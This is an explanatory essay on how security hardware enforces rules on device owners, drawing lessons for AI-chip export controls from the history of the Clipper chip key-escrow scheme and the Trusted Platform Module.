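# What the Clipper chip, the TPM, hardware copy protection and Intel SGX teach about enforcing controls on AI chips

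## How a chip can enforce rules on its own owner

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, to China and some other countries. The US government still allows sales of Nvidia's H200, an older data-centre chip, to China case by case, as *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) reports. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI 2026) puts the total smuggled through 2025 at the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power for AI. The range is wide because much of the smuggling goes undetected. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor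 and a reseller on its way to the user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Some researchers and members of Congress therefore want the chip itself to help enforce the restrictions, for example by supplying evidence of its location or by ceasing to work when its licence runs out.

Security hardware is much older than AI chips. It is a chip, or part of one, that keeps secrets and enforces rules even against the device's owner, and telephones, personal computers, disc players and game consoles have all carried it. Its few building blocks can be explained with the example of a rented machine. Suppose a company lends a workshop a computer-controlled cutting machine and charges by the hour, using software in the machine to count the hours. The lender is in another city and wants to know that nobody has altered the software since delivery.

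### Secret keys and approved software

The lender can't rely on the machine simply reporting its own condition over the internet, because altered software can send the same report as the original. The lender needs an answer that only the original machine in its original state can produce, and producing it requires a secret.

The secret is usually a private key, a very large number paired with another number called the public key. The chip uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot in practice forge one. If the private key were stored in an ordinary file, the workshop could copy it to a laptop and sign whatever it liked. The maker therefore puts the key in a part of the chip that can sign with it but has no function for reading it out.

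Security also depends on how the key gets into the chip. *RFC 9334*, a 2023 document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from one of the main internet standards bodies, describes two ways. The factory can generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, but it must then guard both the generator and the path to the chip, because a thief could copy the key at either point. Or the chip can generate its own key pair and never release the secret half. The maker then only has to prevent anyone from slipping a false public key into its records.

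Keys also control what the machine runs. The maker signs its software with a private key that it keeps on its premises, and builds the matching public key into memory that nobody can rewrite. When the workshop switches the machine on, a small fixed program in the chip checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software checks the piece after it, and so on up to the program that counts the hours. If a check fails, the machine does not start. This process is called secure boot, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common feature of personal computers.

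The workshop can be allowed to read this public key, as long as it can't replace it. The key holder, the party whose keys determine what the hardware accepts, reveals or permits, decides which software is approved. Even if the workshop wrote safer software for its own machine, the machine would reject it without the key holder's signature. A signature confirms a program's origin but not its quality, so the machine will still start a signed program that has a serious flaw.

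### Remote attestation

Secure boot acts on the spot, but the lender in the other city learns nothing from it. For that there is remote attestation: a signed statement from a chip that tells a distant party which chip it is and what software it runs. In the scheme that Birkholz and colleagues set out, with some of their options left aside, it goes like this:

1. As the machine starts, each piece of software takes a fingerprint of the next one before handing over control. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the program's code, and it changes if the code changes. The machine stores the fingerprints where later software cannot alter them.
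2. The lender sends the machine an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the lender's number together with its private key.
4. The machine sends back the signed statement. With it goes a certificate, in which the maker confirms under its own signature that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The lender checks both signatures, makes sure the number is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprints with a list of known good values.

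Because the number is unpredictable, the workshop can't record a good answer in January and replay it in June. The certificate lets the lender, who trusts the maker, also trust every chip the maker vouches for without examining each one.

A maker's certificate shows only that *some* genuine chip answered, so a lender who cares which machine it was needs a record of that machine's own key. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A newly signed reply can also contain old information. If the machine took its fingerprints at start-up, the lender learns only what started, perhaps days ago, and the machine's state may change a moment after the reply.

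A larger limitation is that attestation alone prevents nothing. Someone has to act on the result in a way the computer's owner wants to avoid. Birkholz and colleagues give the examples of a bank's system that will not transact with a computer in an unknown state, and a healthcare system that will not send it medical records. The lender has no such leverage over a cutting machine that works without its approval. It can create some by having the approved software stop the machine unless it receives a new signed licence every hundred hours. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence of this general kind for AI chips.

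### Tamper resistance and revocation

All of this works only if the workshop cannot read the chip's private key or replace the maker's public key. Mathematics cannot protect either key from someone who opens the case. If the workshop had the private key, it could alter the machine and use another device to send the lender validly signed statements that the machine was unaltered. O'Gara and colleagues see the same weakness in remote location checks, which work only if owners cannot read the keys in their chips.

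Tamper resistance is physical design that makes it hard to open or alter a chip without destroying its secrets. O'Gara and colleagues use more specific terms. Tamper-proof measures stop every relevant attacker, given their capabilities and budgets. Tamper-resistant measures make tampering too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all. Tamper-evident measures, such as a seal across the cover of the cutting machine, let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but don't prevent it. Tamper-respondent measures react to an attack, for instance by erasing the keys when someone lifts the cover.

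These definitions include budgets because a chip's resistance depends on how much it costs to attack, and a state may easily afford an attack that a workshop cannot. Attacks can also become cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues note that microscopes able to image a chip's structure are falling in price, and that the methods manufacturers use to find faults in their own chips also help attackers.

The best-known warning is Anderson and Kuhn's 1990s paper *Tamper Resistance*, which concluded that "trusting tamper resistance is problematic". Attackers routinely broke smartcards, the small chip cards used in pay television and electronic purses. Even a processor that a government signals agency had called the most secure generally available turned out to be vulnerable. Chips have changed a great deal since then, so the paper is weak evidence about any particular modern design, but it is better evidence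 that official assurances of security can be wrong.

Revocation can limit the damage from a compromise by withdrawing trust from the affected key or device. The lender keeps a list of keys it no longer accepts, and a machine whose key is on the list fails its next check even if its signature is valid. Birkholz and colleagues mention reduced access, removal from service and repair as possible responses to a machine that fails.

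How much revocation helps depends on what went wrong. If one chip's key leaks, the lender can revoke it and exclude only that machine. If the maker put the same key into every machine of a model, revoking it also excludes customers who did nothing wrong, so the maker may well hesitate. If ordinary software has a flaw, the maker can publish a corrected version and the lender can stop accepting the old version's fingerprint. A flaw in the fixed start-up program or the circuits may remain until somebody replaces the chip. Revocation cannot make a leaked secret safe again, and it works only if the lender learns of the problem and the machine still needs something from the lender.

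### When the owner is the adversary

In much of everyday computer security, the owner and the defender are on the same side. A phone's lock, for example, protects its owner from thieves. O'Gara and colleagues point out that work on chip security has largely aimed to protect users' privacy and confidentiality, whereas the user is a possible attacker when a chip monitors compliance with a rule. The circuits can be the same in both cases, but the owner's incentives differ. A phone's owner has every reason to install a security update, while the workshop has a reason to skip the update that fixes the hour counter.

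The lender's control over the rented machine is easier to justify because the lender owns it. Someone who buys a games console or a computer owns it and may see no reason why anyone else should control it.

Unlike a remote intruder, owners also have the device itself. They can open it, measure it, and buy another if they ruin it. According to USENIX's *Tamper Resistance*, a conference summary of Kuhn's talk on his paper with Anderson, Kuhn said that cryptography usually assumes attackers cannot get at the keys or observe the computation, while applications such as pay television give them plenty of access to the hardware. He considered three classes of attacker: clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations.

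The maker also has to settle the hardware design before the sale, while the owner can study it for as long as the device is worth using. O'Gara and colleagues consider this somewhat less of a problem for AI chips, because they assume a working life of around three years. Attackers would then have to start again with each generation, provided that the new chips fix the flaws of the old.

Not every owner needs special tools to get around a chip's rules. If one well-equipped laboratory extracts a key that many chips share, or finds a weakness that software alone can exploit, it can pass the result to owners who have never opened a chip.

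O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from earlier work to describe how far owners will go to get around a chip's rules. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not care who notices. A workshop that rents a machine and hopes to rent again next year is probably near the minimal end, and a seal plus an occasional visit may be enough to keep it honest. The seal is useless against someone who has stolen the machine. A buyer of smuggled AI chips looks more like the thief than the workshop, at least as far as the exporter's inspectors are concerned.

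### Degrees of compulsion

The technology doesn't explain why a maker would build in such hardware or why a buyer would accept it. In most of the historical cases no statute required it, though people often describe it as something governments impose. The pressure took several forms.

| Form of compulsion | What refusal costs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The maker may not lawfully sell the product | Copy controls in digital audio recorders in the United States |
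| Government purchasing | The maker loses the government as a customer | The Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for US agencies |
| Export rules | The maker loses foreign sales | The proposed Chip Security Act |
| Private licence | The maker cannot get the keys for playing protected films | DVD players |
| Platform requirement | The computer does not qualify for the dominant operating system | The Trusted Platform Module, a security component that Windows 11 requires |
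| Maker's choice | Buyers who object must buy something else | Game consoles, and Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors |

A mandate, in the broad sense, is a requirement from any source to include the hardware, so every form except the maker's own choice counts as one. The forms can overlap. For example, the Chip Security Act would be a statute, but the version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) works through export rules. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a security mechanism on covered chips that go to foreign countries or change hands within them.

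A private contract can bind a company as tightly as a law. A company that makes film players, for example, has no business if its players cannot lawfully play films, whatever else the law allows. Controls that depend only on the maker's choice are the least secure for anyone who relies on the hardware, because the maker can change its mind.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions apply to all of these products. The first is about adoption, because a chip can't enforce rules if nobody installs it. It covers who wanted the hardware in the device, who paid for it, and what persuaded makers to include it. O'Gara and colleagues write that the Clipper chip was never widely used because of privacy concerns and weaknesses in the technology.

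Circumvention is any way of using the device without obeying the rule that its hardware was meant to enforce. The useful details about each case are what kind of weakness was exploited, who reported it and whether the maker could repair it. The damage from a single circumvention varies widely. A lender who loses track of one machine in a thousand can stay in business, but one unprotected copy of a film can supply everyone who wants it.

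Whether to trust the key holder is a question about power more than engineering. The workshop may accept that the lender counts its hours but still object to hardware that could report what it is cutting, or that lets the lender shut the machine down during a dispute. Critics of the Chip Security Act have raised the same worry about AI chips, warning of a "Clipper Chip 2.0". The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill provides no means of reading anyone's communications, and that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

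That leaves market resistance, which needs no technical skill. Makers can lobby against a requirement or leave the feature out, and buyers can complain, delay or find another supplier. China was already turning to other suppliers before any law required location checks on AI chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that even the American decision to sell China H200s does not appear to be changing its push to build its own AI chips and software.

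## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

The Clipper chip failed mainly because few people bought it. The US government announced it in April 1993 as an encryption chip for telephones. It was meant to give the public stronger encryption than most commercial products offered, while letting government agents with a court order listen in. According to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, only one product contained it, a telephone encryptor from AT&T, and the chip was defunct by 1996. Nvidia now cites the episode as a warning against controls on AI chips, but people who took part in it still disagree about why the chip failed.

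### An encrypted telephone

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that connected between a telephone and its handset. If both callers had one, the boxes digitized and encrypted their speech. The boxes agreed on a new key for each call and displayed a four-character code, which the callers could read aloud to check that nobody was intercepting the call with a third box. The cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published algorithm with a 56-bit key. Matt Blaze, who was then starting his career as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the box made both legal and illegal eavesdropping effectively infeasible with the technology of the time.

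*Bush Administration Memo on Digital Telephony* shows that President George H. W. Bush had already approved a plan, at the end of 1991, to deal first with wiretaps on digital telephone networks and about a year later with encryption. AT&T's product made encryption an urgent problem. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly drew up plans for an alternative that the police could tap.

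In *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600 During Phase II*, a secret memo written on December 23, 1992, an FBI official urged the bureau's director to seek immediate White House approval for asking AT&T to switch to the new chip. Censors later blacked out most of the memo, but in the legible part the official worried that if news of an "exploitable" chip broke before the incoming Clinton administration had approved the plan, the new administration might disown it to avoid a controversy.

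FBI director William Sessions (1993) reported to the new White House in a February briefing, *Clipper Encryption*, that AT&T would have made 10,000 telephone encryption devices with DES by April. He wanted the government to buy 9,000 devices with the Clipper chip instead. They would cost about $1,000 each, half the price of the secure telephones that agencies commonly used, for a total of about $9 million. The preferred source of money was a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. AT&T agreed to change its product. It recalled the DES model and announced a Clipper version, the TSD-3600E, at the same time as the government announced the chip.

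### Lawful access, step by step

The government's scheme was a form of key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a user's key and releases it under stated conditions. It used a secret cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had designed. Skipjack's key was 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than a DES key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there were 2<sup>24</sup>, or almost 17 million, times as many keys to try.

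Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key, called the unit key. Sessions described how these keys would be made. Two parties would each create a random number on a separate laptop and carry it on a floppy disk to a secure room at Mykotronx, the company that supplied the chips. A workstation there would combine the two numbers and use the result to generate the unit keys, and the staff would then destroy the disks.

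Two agencies then each received a share of every unit key. People usually call these shares halves, but each was as long as the key. To rebuild the key, one compares the shares digit by digit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Someone with only one random share learns nothing about the key, because every digit could still be 0 or 1.

A wiretap would have gone as follows, according to Blaze's account:

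1. At the start of a call the two devices agree on a session key, which they use for that call only.
2. The chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its unit key. It puts the result into a Law Enforcement Access Field together with its serial number and a check value, encrypts the whole field with a key common to all Clipper devices, and sends it ahead of the conversation. The chip at the other end will not decrypt anything until it has received a field that passes its check.
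3. Agents with legal authority for the wiretap, normally a court order, intercept both the field and the call. They open the field with the common key and read the serial number.
4. They give the serial number to the two escrow agencies, and each agency returns its share of the unit key.
5. The agents combine the shares, use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

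The escrow agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's automated systems division. *Encryption policy for the global information infrastructure* describes the agents notifying both agencies by fax.

The chip could not check whether a judge had signed an order. Splitting the key between two agencies protected users if one was dishonest, but if both released their shares, calls could be decrypted without a warrant. Because the unit key was permanent, only rules and procedures could stop agents from using it on calls made after an order had expired. If the government lost the list of stored keys, it would lose its own access, and if the list leaked, others could listen too. Sessions recognized this dependence on the keys and wrote that the procedures had to be flawless and also had to "create a strong perception"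 that they were.

### Purchases, export licences and persuasion

No law required anyone to make or buy a Clipper device. The government relied on its own purchasing, on export controls and on persuading AT&T.

Blaze writes that the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the new boxes in return for AT&T's cooperation. In February 1994, the government adopted the technology as a federal standard to make it easier for agencies to buy escrowed devices. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from the think tank New America, says officials hoped such purchases would lead the rest of the market to adopt the technology. Companies that wanted government business would have to follow the standard, and might then find it simplest to sell the same equipment to everyone.

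Export rules put pressure on companies that had no interest in government contracts. American law classed encryption as a munition. Companies could sell strong encryption freely at home but needed a State Department licence to export it, and in 1994 the department would refuse most applications for software with keys longer than 40 bits. The rules also affected products sold in the United States. Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that manufacturers often made only a version weak enough to export and sold it everywhere. The legal scholar Froomkin wrote in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996) that keeping strong mass-market encryption from spreading abroad had been a major goal of US policy for two decades or more. Clipper products would be both strong and exportable, so the government was offering companies a way to avoid restrictions it had imposed itself.

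Clipper was not widely adopted. A programmed chip cost $26 and AT&T's box about $1,000. Crypto Museum's *AT&T TSD-3600-E*, which draws partly on Blaze, reports that the US government was the only major customer and that many of the boxes sat unopened for over ten years. The 9,000 units in Sessions's briefing were a proposal, so they are weak evidence of how many boxes AT&T sold. Only two of the five versions of the TSD-3600 that AT&T produced between 1992 and 1996 contained Clipper. The others used DES, a proprietary cipher about as strong as DES, or a weak 40-bit cipher for export.

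Officials insisted that the scheme was voluntary, but some of their colleagues had already concluded that a voluntary scheme would fail. *FBI Files* (1995), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group opposed to Clipper, announced the release of government documents that EPIC had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. By EPIC's account, the FBI, with the NSA's agreement, had strongly advocated outlawing encryption that did not give the police immediate access. The documents came out in August 1995, too late to explain the hostility of 1993, but they confirmed a suspicion that many of the chip's first critics had voiced. A ban never became law. A 1994 statute on wiretaps in telephone networks expressly left customers free to encrypt their calls, and it required carriers to decrypt a call only if they had supplied the encryption and had the means to undo it.

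### The case for Clipper

The chip's best-known advocates were Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who advised the FBI. Baker defended the chip to a hostile audience in an article in the technology magazine *Wired* and an online question-and-answer session. Denning debated critics online and wrote articles for journals and newspapers. Her article *Crime and Crypto on Information Superhighway* says encryption protects people against espionage, sabotage and fraud but can also enable crime. She presented Clipper as a way to keep the benefits of encryption without giving up wiretaps.

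The case for Clipper was better than its reception suggests. In 1993 hardly anyone encrypted telephone calls, and the police could already tap them. Switching from an ordinary telephone to a Clipper device protected a caller from every eavesdropper without access to the escrowed keys.

Denning also addressed the objection that a secret cipher might hide a weakness. She led a panel of academic and industry experts that the government allowed to review Skipjack. They found no significant risk that a shortcut could break it, and estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what trying every DES key cost then. This matches the difference in key length. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer, and if the cost of computing halves every 18 months, 24 bits take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to overcome. The panel's findings about the cipher had no bearing on whether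 people should trust the agencies that held the keys.

At a hearing in 1994, Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a sophisticated criminal or terrorist would use the one code to which the government held the keys. Baker answered that question many years later, telling Jarvis and Martin that the NSA knew criminals could write their own encryption but expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. The agency worried far more, he said, about the products of large companies. On this view, Clipper could succeed without catching the most careful criminals, as long as ordinary people, including ordinary criminals, used it without thinking about it. It therefore needed mass adoption, which a voluntary scheme couldn't guarantee.

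### Blaze's finding and the official reply

In 1994 Blaze tested a prototype computer card from the same family, which the NSA had given him, and found that the check for a valid access field was too weak. A determined user could keep the strong cipher while sending a field that was useless to the government. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

NIST replied on 2 June, in a statement that Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. The agency said the chip still met its "basic design objective" of giving users secure communications while letting the police benefit from lawful wiretaps. It said the designers had known about the weakness and accepted it as a trade-off. According to NIST, the technique took too long to be practical for telephone calls, and the NSA had added safeguards to the production version of the card. NIST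 also argued that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a product without escrow.

NIST's point about telephones was fair, and Blaze himself had noted the delay. But at the end of its reply, NIST also conceded that there were easier ways to escape the wiretap. That matters more than the flaw because, if that was true, a stronger check would have made little difference to anyone determined to escape.

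### Rival explanations of the failure

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the chip. In their view it confirmed fears of unforeseen weaknesses and suggested that the government was unfit to dictate technical standards. The flaw was an embarrassment, but Clipper was already in serious trouble when the press learned of it. They report that when NIST invited public comments in 1993, only two of the 320 were favourable. A trade association of 26 large computer companies, including AT&T, had criticised the economics of the plan that spring. In a poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

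Blaze accepts that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but thinks escrow would probably have failed even with a sturdier mechanism. A growing database of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target for thieves. The scheme also tied encryption to special hardware just as ordinary software was becoming able to do the same job at almost no extra cost per copy.

Whether Clipper made encryption more expensive depended on the product. AT&T quoted the government about $1,000 for a box with either DES or Clipper, so the chip did not raise the price of that product. Clipper compared much worse on computers, where a software company could add encryption to a million copies of a program without buying a million chips. The NSA made this harder to fix by keeping Skipjack's design secret. Software companies couldn't write their own versions, and buyers had to get the chips from a single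 supplier.

Free software was a weaker competitor than its fame suggests. The programmer Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy, a program for encrypting email and files, in 1991, and it had spread around the world despite the export rules. Several of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees thought it was far too difficult for most users. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called the program "background noise" in policy circles, where officials worried more about commercial products.

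Many of those who commented to NIST in 1993 did not want the government to hold the keys at all. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, objected that his field had just freed people from relying on a third party to protect their keys, and that escrow would bring the third party back. Dividing each key between two agencies did little to address these objections, because both agencies belonged to the executive branch, which also carries out the wiretaps. Sessions's briefing had mentioned private custodians as a possibility. By 1996 the administration was proposing them, which suggests it had come to see government custody as a liability.

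Jarvis and Martin weighed such explanations by interviewing people who had been involved. Between October 2020 and March 2021 they requested 55 interviews. About 30% of those approached replied and just over 20% agreed, which left about a dozen interviewees, including Baker, Denning and McConnell, as well as industry lobbyists and privacy campaigners. They asked everyone the same questions and compared the answers with documents from the period. They concluded that the decisive factor was industry's argument that escrow would shut American companies out of foreign markets.

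Companies argued that a German bank was unlikely to buy a product to which the US government held the keys if it could buy one without escrow elsewhere. A software trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones, and at least 48 of the foreign products used DES. Microsoft led the lobbying, much of it through trade associations, and some of the companies involved also supported the civil liberties groups. McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that industry had been the strongest voice and the biggest factor. Denning thought industry had played perhaps the largest role. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, did not think there was a single cause, but he recalled that everyone understood the policy could not work if companies did not want it to.

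Only Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, dissented. He did not see industry as a big influence and gave most weight to court rulings against the export rules and to public anger about privacy. Daniel Bernstein, a student who wanted to publish an encryption program, had persuaded a Californian judge in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. A judge in Washington dismissed a similar challenge by the engineer Phil Karn in the same year. McConnell, who was closer to the decision than George, said that the policy papers sent to senior officials and the president never treated such cases as material. The rulings also came too late to have caused the original chip's failure. Legislation doesn't explain much either, since Congress passed neither the bills to promote escrow nor the bills to loosen restrictions on encryption.

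A dozen interviews are a small sample, and the people who agreed to talk may differ from those who did not. They were recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and many had reputations to protect. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge most of these limitations. An official might also prefer to believe that Microsoft's money defeated escrow than that the other side had the better argument. Still, officials who had defended escrow and lobbyists who had fought it gave matching accounts, which is some evidence that those accounts are accurate.

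The study and the New America history also partly explain different events. Kehl and colleagues write about the end of the original chip, while Jarvis and Martin ask why the government gave up on escrow altogether several years later. Jarvis and Martin discount Blaze's paper partly because the government was still pursuing the policy in 1997. That is a good reason to doubt that the flaw ended escrow, but it doesn't show that the flaw was harmless to Clipper. Most plausibly, the chip was failing before 1994 because it lacked willing buyers and makers, the flaw made it harder to defend, and fear for exports then prevented its successors from taking hold.

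Distrust and the fear of lost sales were linked, because foreign customers had even less reason than Americans to trust US agencies with their keys, and they could buy elsewhere. Baker saw a similar link in the politics. He doubted that privacy groups could have won alone, but thought they usually win when allied with Silicon Valley. He also complained that nobody had looked closely at industry's claim that it would lose sales. Perhaps other governments could have held the keys for products sold in their own countries, so that Turkish courts, for example, would have authority over access to devices sold in Turkey. Nobody tried this on any scale, so the lost sales remained a forecast. The administration could not rebut it because, as Baker put it, "nobody relies on" the NSA for market studies.

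### Key recovery and the end of the export rules

The government gave up the chip but kept the idea of escrow. Walker (1994), who testified to Congress in May 1994 against Clipper and the rigid export rules, was already on a NIST working group looking for ways to do escrow in software. Under the proposals that followed, companies would build escrow into their own products, and private agents certified by the government would hold the keys. Critics called these proposals Clipper II and Clipper III.

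By 1996 officials preferred the term "key recovery". They marketed it as a service that customers would want for themselves, since people lose keys and companies need to read the files of employees who leave. A company may well want a spare key to its stored files, but the police also wanted keys to telephone calls, and a company has little use for those once a call is over.

The government's main inducement was now permission to export. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building products with key recovery. The licences lasted six months at a time, and a company could lose its licence if it showed no progress. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and the encryption company RSA, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, which grew to more than fifty members. It is unclear how many of them were sincere.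 Less than a year later Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, wrote in a newspaper that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to everyone's personal and professional lives. He told Jarvis and Martin that some members had wanted to help and others simply had not wanted to refuse the government outright.

Expert opinion was moving the other way. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered, recommended that "no law should bar" any form of encryption within the United States (quoted in Kehl and colleagues). It also advised relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them. *The Risks of Key Recovery* (1997), by about a dozen specialists including Blaze and Diffie, concluded that systems with a recovery feature are inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use than similar systems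 without one, and that building them on the scale the police wanted was far beyond the field's experience. These objections applied to private key holders as much as to government ones, so transferring the keys to private holders did not answer them.

Escrow also needed other countries to take part, and most would not. France supported the American proposals. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds, and Britain's new government backed away from escrow in 1997. That year the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse it, and the European Commission rejected it. Jarvis and Martin treat these refusals as ending any hope of a system that could satisfy both the police and exporters.

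The government relaxed the export rules in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's list of munitions to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with possible military uses. In September 1998 the administration allowed exports of 56-bit products without a licence and dropped the demand for key recovery plans. A year later it announced that it would remove almost all restrictions on retail encryption of any key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000, though restrictions remained on exports to countries under sanctions and to some foreign government buyers.

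It is hard to measure whether encryption hurt the police as much as they had feared. Blaze cites the official wiretap report for 2010, in which investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and it never stopped them from recovering the evidence. Those figures exclude any wiretap the police did not attempt because they expected encryption to defeat it. Baker told Jarvis and Martin in 2021 that the NSA had been right about criminals and terrorists, and that the worst effects of unbreakable encryption were only beginning to appear.

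After the export rules changed, most engineers abandoned the short keys those rules had produced in the 1990s, but a great deal of software still supported them, largely unnoticed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force some web browsers and websites to use these keys, which by then took only hours to crack.

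## The Trusted Platform Module, from 1999 to Windows 11

Unlike the Clipper chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) came into wide use. The TPM is a small security component that stores keys, records which software a computer started, and signs that record. Five computer companies launched the project in October 1999, and almost every new Windows PC now has a TPM. Critics warned in 2002 that such hardware would let software companies and film studios control other people's computers. Very little of that happened on PCs for twenty years, but then online games began to restrict players whose computers failed a check that relies on the TPM.

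### How a TPM protects a disk

The first TPMs were separate chips on the motherboard. Many newer ones are programs that run in a protected part of the main processor. Both kinds have registers for the fingerprints of start-up software that remote attestation uses. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only ask the TPM to mix in another fingerprint:

new value = hash(old value followed by new fingerprint)

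A hash function produces the fingerprints, and any change in its input changes the result unpredictably. The register has a fixed value when the computer starts, so its final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A malicious program that starts third cannot erase the evidence that it ran, because it would have to find an input that produces the value of a clean start, which is infeasible in practice.

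Disk encryption uses this record without sending it to anyone. Microsoft's version, BitLocker, arrived with Windows Vista in the winter of 2006 to 2007. On a laptop it works roughly like this:

1. The owner turns on encryption, and Windows encrypts the disk with a random key. The TPM encrypts that key and ties it to the register values of a normal start-up. Windows saves the encrypted key on the disk.
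2. At the next start-up, each program takes the fingerprint of the next one and adds it to the registers.
3. The Windows start-up program passes the encrypted key back to the TPM. If the registers hold the expected values, the TPM decrypts the key and Windows can read the disk.
4. If any value differs, the TPM does not release the key, and Windows asks for a 48-digit recovery key.

A thief who moves the disk to another computer can't read it, because the other computer has a different TPM. Replacing the start-up software with a version that steals the key doesn't work either, because the fingerprints change. But if the thief has the whole, unaltered laptop, the TPM releases the key at every normal start unless the owner has also set a PIN. Since 2019, several researchers have shown they could read the key on its way from a separate TPM chip to the processor. Putting the TPM inside the processor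 removes that weakness. In 2010, the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky extracted secrets from inside a TPM chip after months of laboratory work.

The recovery key brought back a form of key escrow that closely resembles the key recovery the Clinton administration tried to promote in 1996. Many home PCs automatically save a copy of the key in the owner's Microsoft account, and *Forbes* reported in January 2026 that Microsoft had given the FBI the keys to three laptops under a warrant. Owners put up with the saved copy because they could lose their files without it.

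### From office laptops to a Windows requirement

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance on 11 October 1999. Metzger (1999) forwarded their announcement, *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join*, to a cryptography mailing list. By April 2000 the alliance had about 70 members, according to The Register's *Intel, MS, other names face fresh privacy row* (2000), which predicted a dispute over privacy. Companies had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn more about its plans.

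Intel had recently been through such a dispute on its own, when the public reacted badly to a serial number in its Pentium III processors that software could read. *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), the most widely read attack on the project, suggested that this had led Intel to seek "safety in numbers". Its author was the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, one of the two people who issued the 1990s warning about tamper resistance.

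The alliance released its first specification in January 2001. IBM was already fitting encryption chips to its desktop computers, and Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001) reports that the alliance expected large companies to buy first, because they wanted to keep data in-house. IBM added the chips to its ThinkPad laptops in May 2002. In April 2003 a new body, the Trusted Computing Group, took over the specifications and invited all 200 members of the old alliance to join (Fisher, *Trusted Computing Group Forms*, 2003).

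The US government then helped create a market for the TPM by buying computers that contained one. In 2006 a burglar stole a laptop and disk with the personal details of about 26 million veterans and military personnel, and federal agencies came under pressure to encrypt their portable computers. In July 2007 the Defense Department told its components to buy new computers with a TPM wherever one was available. The government had planned to create a market for Clipper telephones in the same way, but with the TPM the department was protecting its own data and did not ask for access to anyone else's.

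TPMs became common in home computers later. From about 2013 Intel and then AMD offered TPM functions inside their processors, so PC makers no longer needed to buy a separate chip. The Trusted Computing Group published version 2.0 of the specification in 2014. From 28 July 2016 Microsoft required makers of new Windows 10 models to include TPM 2.0 and ship it switched on. Owners of older PCs could still use Windows 10 without a TPM.

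Windows 11, which Microsoft released in October 2021, was the first version to require TPM 2.0 of owners as well. Microsoft argued in its *Windows 11 Security Book* (2023) that organisations wanted proof of a device's integrity before giving it access to anything. Free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. Businesses that wanted further security updates had to pay $61 per computer for the first year, and the price doubles in each of the next two. Hale's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (2026) attributes recent upgrades mainly to this rising cost.

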